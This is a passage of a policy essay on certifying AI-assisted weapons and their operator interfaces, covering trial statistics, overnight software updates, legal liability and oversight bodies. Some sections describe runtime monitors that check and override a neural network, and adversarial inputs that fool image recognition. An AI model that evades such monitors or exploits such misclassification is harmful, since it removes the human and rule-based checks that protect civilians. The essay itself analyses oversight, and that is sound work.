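The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If three operators did 100 trials each, the result mostly describes those three people. If the testers split the 300 trials among ten conditions, such as snow, dusk and dust, each condition gets only 30 trials and its limit is about 9.5%.

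The trials set no limit on the failure rate in conditions outside the test. Suppose operators fail on 1% of vehicles in the open but on 30% of camouflaged ones, which the test did not include. If the enemy camouflages a quarter of its vehicles, the overall failure rate is about 8%. Once the enemy learns that the camouflage works, it will camouflage all its vehicles, and the rate will rise to 30%. Civil aviation does not have this problem, because a display that works badly in fog does not make fog more common.

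Testers also overlook conditions by accident. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) sorts crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 by cause. In half of them, the car had probably braked for an obstacle that did not exist, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another 33% followed unexpected behaviour by other people. Missed obstacles caused 10%, and bad planning caused 7%. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, says developers had anticipated only the two rarest kinds.

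The figures are three years old, and because they are shares of crashes, they do not show how dangerous the cars were. They do support her point that real use reveals failures designers did not foresee. Cummings warns that weapons makers who test only in simulation may never discover such failures, and she wants governments to invest in physical test ranges. A range would catch many problems with sensors and screens, but it can't reproduce a tactic the enemy has yet to invent.

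Realistic test material is also hard to get. The European Defence Agency describes military data as often scarce, incomplete or too specific, and new missions can make existing data obsolete. Developers can generate artificial images, but someone has to show that the images resemble what operators will see in the field.

### When the software changes overnight

In the example of the hidden batteries, the air force retrains its software before the next day's mission. The European Defence Agency acknowledges that repeating the whole approval process could take longer than the operation allows. It recommends "incremental qualification", in which the authority assesses each change as it is made, but leaves the authorities and developers to devise the method.

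Certifying an interface after the enemy changes the conditions is difficult because trials with people take a long time. If a trial with one operator takes ten minutes, 300 trials take 50 hours. One test team could complete 60 in a ten-hour night. If no operator failed, those trials would support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 5%. In the same night, the team could test the software alone on many thousands of recorded images. A rapid update can therefore arrive with good evidence about the software but very little about the people who use it. That is a problem if the update changes the kind of mistake the software makes, because operators who have learned that it confuses tractors with tanks may not be looking for a different error.

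Five teams could finish all 300 trials overnight if the force had enough testers and rested operators. The authority could use fewer resources by deciding in advance which changes are minor. Every new version would have to pass the old tests and new ones for whatever prompted the update, and its approval would expire after a few weeks unless trials with operators confirmed it.

American naval aviation already uses a form of provisional approval. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) mentions two programmes in which aircraft refuelled in flight with little human involvement. Both flew under interim clearances, which require extra precautions and are not meant for general fleet use. An updated targeting screen could likewise start with experienced operators, a lower workload and a second reviewer.

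The European Defence Agency describes rapid approval as weighing the safety of the system and its users against the aims of the mission. This leaves out civilians near the target and friendly forces who do not use the system. A ministry that adopted the idea would have to consider their safety too.

Monitoring the system while it runs can make up for some of the missing evidence. The agency expects AI to shift the balance from checks during development to this "runtime assurance". Software monitors for deviations and responds with a planned action, such as alerting the operator, switching to a backup or turning off some functions.

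Costello and Adams report that participants at a US Navy summit in June 2021 applied this to a drone that refuels from a tanker aircraft. A neural network uses a camera to find the drogue, the basket at the end of the fuel hose. Because nobody can fully verify the network, its output is checked by a simpler program with fixed rules, which engineers can certify by established methods. The program keeps the drone inside a defined space behind the tanker, which the participants called a "corridor of autonomy", and overrides the network if necessary.

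A similar monitor could enforce a weapon's limits on area, time and number of launches, but to recognise an ambulance inside the area, the monitor would need the same kind of AI it is supposed to check. The refuelling design also depends on satellite positioning, which an enemy can jam.

Monitoring the results of attacks is too slow to be the main safeguard. Suppose a new tactic raises the share of wrong attacks to 5%. After 20 attacks, there is still a 36% chance that none has been wrong, and if one has, investigators may take weeks to find out. When software nominates targets, a force can look for earlier signs. If reviewers suddenly reject twice as many nominations, or the software receives many images unlike those in its training data, the approval could lapse until someone has identified the cause.

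### Cummings's case for certification

Cummings had already argued in 2019 that the debate about autonomous weapons should focus on "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. Her argument, in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), runs roughly as follows:

1. Human control during an attack often means little. Someone 4,000 miles away can launch a weapon, or watch it until impact, without being in a position to decide well.
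2. People under time pressure make deadly mistakes. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors.
3. Machines already outperform people against fixed, well-mapped targets. A Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a building from more than 1,000 miles away with greater accuracy than a pilot.
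4. The decisions that matter most therefore come before the attack. Commanders should certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Testing should show that the weapon can identify and engage it better than a person could in similar circumstances.
5. In 2019, weapons that relied on machine learning did not meet this standard for moving or unexpected targets. If one ever did, armed forces would have an obligation to use it.
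6. Manufacturers and the armed services should bear the burden of proof, under international standards, and manufacturers should lose their indemnity for accidents on the battlefield.

The third and fourth steps rest partly on the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. The United States meant to hit a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the Central Intelligence Agency had provided the wrong coordinates and the reviewers had not noticed. Cummings takes this as evidence that the human choice of target is what needs certifying. It is also evidence that such certification can fail even when people have days to do it. She accepts this but replies that responsibility for the mistake was at least clear.

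Whether an autonomous weapon is "better than a person" depends on the person's equipment. A weapon could outperform the poorly equipped Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and still perform badly. A fair trial would compare the weapon with trained operators who have the best available interface and the same information. Otherwise, a supplier could make its weapon look good by giving the operators a poor interface.

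The evidence for the fifth step is now old. Cummings showed that an algorithm recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but failed when they were at odd angles, as vehicles on a battlefield often are. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, and Maven now marks possible targets in live video. But Maven's error rate is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system would meet her standard.

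Cummings's more recent work does not settle this either. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* proposes keeping generative AI out of weapon control until developers can predict its hallucinations, or made-up answers. Much of her evidence comes from GPT-4, a model released in 2023. In her 2026 paper, she adds that generative AI cannot do mathematics reliably, but AI models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. That progress does not show that a model can recognise a camouflaged lorry. A certifying authority would have to test the current model on the actual task rather than rely on earlier models' failures or the current model's success at other tasks.

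Cummings still opposes a general ban on AI in weapons, because the same technology runs household devices and plans the routes of commercial aircraft. She still wants certification, because weapons move too fast for people to oversee directly.

### Can a certificate replace judgment about an attack?

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that even an excellent test record is not enough. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average may still make one that any soldier would have avoided. In adversarial tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. The law requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, and Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that a force meets this duty if it removes a person who could have caught the error.

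They give that person three roles: to act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, to be someone who can be held responsible if the attack is a crime, and to make the decision to kill as a moral agent, which a machine is not.

Suppose a certified weapon would make 1,000 attacks, ten of them wrong. A reviewer in the first role, who can only veto attacks, stops four of the wrong ones and 50 of the right ones. Wrong attacks fall from ten to six because the reviewer cannot add any, but the review also causes 50 missed targets and some delay. The American safety standard allows engineers to examine the software less carefully because a person is checking it, and doing so would remove the benefit.

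Amoroso and Tamburrini also argue that control at the planning stage is not enough. Israel's Harpy NG, a munition that searches for enemy radars, can circle for up to nine hours. In that time, the enemy could move a radar next to a school. A certificate that the weapon reliably finds radars would still be accurate, but the attack might be unlawful.

They rank five levels of control, from a person who selects every target to a weapon that attacks without further human involvement. By default, a person should choose the targets, though software may suggest them. States could agree on exceptions based on what the weapon attacks, where, and how predictable it is. For a planned attack on a fixed target, an operator's confirmation that nothing relevant has changed could be enough. For defences that only shoot down objects such as missiles, a veto could be enough.

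This depends on certifying the interface. Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to understand what the weapon is about to do and why, and they warn that automation bias gets worse when a person's only role is to override. Their fail-safe needs a screen that lets a person notice the school in time, and only trials can show whether people do notice it.

A weapon can be approved and still not be permitted in a particular conflict, as happened with the British Brimstone missile. An earlier version could only search for targets autonomously. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this, so the Royal Air Force had the missiles modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

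In *A Human-Centric Framework* (US Army War College, 2026), Deveraux proposes certifying the people who use the weapon. Operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and simulated missions. If a trained and certified staff then planned a lawful attack, that would count as appropriate human judgment, and nobody would have to approve each target. Deveraux argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when to use them.

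The qualification is a good idea, and aviation licenses pilots as well as certifying aircraft. But control in Deveraux's sense is too easy to achieve. The officers who readied Patriot's launchers in 2003 had chosen its mode and mission but did not intend to fire at an F-18.

### Learning from incidents

Aviation regulators improve their rules by studying accidents. Cummings credits the sharing of accident reports with helping airlines solve problems with automation in the 1990s. US regulators also make companies report crashes of self-driving cars, which allowed her to classify them. She finds, however, that armed forces do not share information about problems with their AI's performance, so policymakers struggle to know where to set limits.

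Armed forces have a legitimate reason for secrecy. If they published that operators miss vehicles under a certain kind of netting, the enemy would know which netting to buy. But secrecy also protects officials and suppliers from embarrassment, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose it serves in a given case.

Deveraux proposes a database of mishaps with autonomous weapons, modelled on the way the Pentagon manages aviation safety. Investigators with technical expertise would examine each unintended attack and send the lessons to the weapon's developers, trainers and users. Deveraux adds that the Army need not always dismiss the commander or operator after a mishap, which matters because people hide mistakes that could end their careers.

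The database should include near misses, like the record of failures in the Senate committee's bill. A certifying authority would need full access, but the public would not. The ministry could, for instance, publish how many incidents involved confusion about the mode without revealing where they happened or what the enemy had done. Britain published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado within about a year of the accident, so some openness is possible even about a weapon that remains in service.

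### Who could say no?

The simplest arrangement is for the military buyer to approve its own purchase. It knows the mission, has access to secret information and can act quickly. The US Navy, Army and Air Force each certify their own aircraft. Costello and Adams point out that if software has not gone through the required development and testing, the appropriate military official can accept the risk, whereas a civil authority cannot and may withhold the aircraft's certificate.

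Accepting a risk can be the right decision in war, because more people may die without a weapon than with an imperfect one. But the official who accepts the risk may be under pressure to get the weapon into service, and the allied pilots and civilians who bear some of that risk have no say in the decision.

Britain separates these roles more clearly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the written case for the aircraft's safety was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the Nimrod was safe. In response, the Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. It regulates all British military flying and is independent of the teams that buy aircraft and the commands that operate them. The United States has no equivalent authority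 covering all its services.

The British authority is part of the Ministry of Defence, so it is less independent of the military than a civil regulator is of an airline. It is still the better model for weapon interfaces, because its staff can see secret evidence and do not depend on a particular weapon's success. It regulates aviation, so Britain would have to extend its powers or create a similar body for targeting software on the ground.

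Allies could also certify weapons together through NATO. They have a direct interest in one another's interfaces, as shown when an American battery killed the crew of the British Tornado. Cummings wants NATO, the United Nations and interested countries to develop specific test protocols and share the cost of test ranges, partly because the US government has significantly cut its AI testing workforce.

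A NATO certificate would require members to show one another the weaknesses of their weapons and to agree on how many errors are acceptable. Both seem unlikely. NATO's drone code, STANAG 4671, sets common requirements but leaves certification to national authorities. A similar arrangement could work for weapon interfaces, with the allies agreeing on how to run a trial and each country setting its own pass mark. Countries that use the same air-defence system could then accept one another's results and avoid repeating hundreds of trials after every update.

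Under purely national approval, the criteria can also differ between states, and a state can relax its own. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise this problem about legal reviews of weapons. A weapon that fails a review today could pass next year without being changed. Requiring the authority to publish its criteria, even if it kept the results secret, would at least make it visible when the criteria were relaxed.

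### Liability and contracts

Cummings wants to end indemnity for manufacturers so that they have a financial reason to prove their weapons are safe. An indemnity normally means the government pays any damages the manufacturer owes. American courts also give military suppliers a defence that can defeat a claim entirely, but only under certain conditions.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.*, from 1988. According to Justice Scalia's opinion, David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but could not get out and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure, and that other equipment blocked its handle. The Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the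 supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Certification could therefore make it harder to sue the supplier. If an authority approved a detailed drawing of a console with a confusing mode label, the supplier could point to that approval. A requirement for results, such as 95% of trained operators noticing a change of mode within three seconds, would probably leave more of the responsibility with the supplier. The duty to warn also covers only known dangers, so a supplier that never tests its console with operators has less to disclose, a gap that compulsory trials would close.

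A U.S. Supreme Court ruling in April 2026 narrowed the protection for contractors in war zones. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was wounded in a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked for Fluor, a military contractor, and Hencely sued it for negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that the Court ruled 6–3 that *Boyle* does not protect a contractor that fails to follow the government's instructions. *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) limits the protection to conduct that "can fairly be treated as the military's own".

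Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* concludes that plaintiffs may now proceed by showing that a company departed from what the government wanted. The law firm Bean Kinney's *A Bombshell for Preemption Precedent* expects this to affect service contracts more than equipment contracts. The change may therefore be small for weapons makers, who already had to meet the specifications under *Boyle*. But a plaintiff can show a departure only if the contract states what the console has to do.

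Lawsuits will probably remain a weak way to enforce interface standards. The dissenting judges in *Hencely* warned that such cases could require sensitive documents and testimony from serving personnel, and a case about targeting software would require even more. Congress could also restore the contractors' protection. Neither ruling concerned foreign civilians, the most likely victims of a mistaken strike, who would face further obstacles in an American court.

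A ministry can use contracts to enforce standards before anyone gets hurt. Without a treaty or new law, it can require trials with operators, a pass mark, access to logs, prompt reports of faults and a new test after each significant update, and it can withhold payment until the supplier complies. However, the ministry can waive its own terms, and usually nobody else can enforce them.

Suppliers can also set terms, but a government may reject them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, describes how the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to drop the human-in-the-loop requirement that kept its Claude model from powering fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026.

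A contract requirement would be harder to waive quietly if payment depended on a finding by an independent defence authority, and if the minister had to tell the legislature whenever the ministry bought a weapon without that finding. The minister could still approve an untested console for use in war, but would have to take responsibility for the decision openly.
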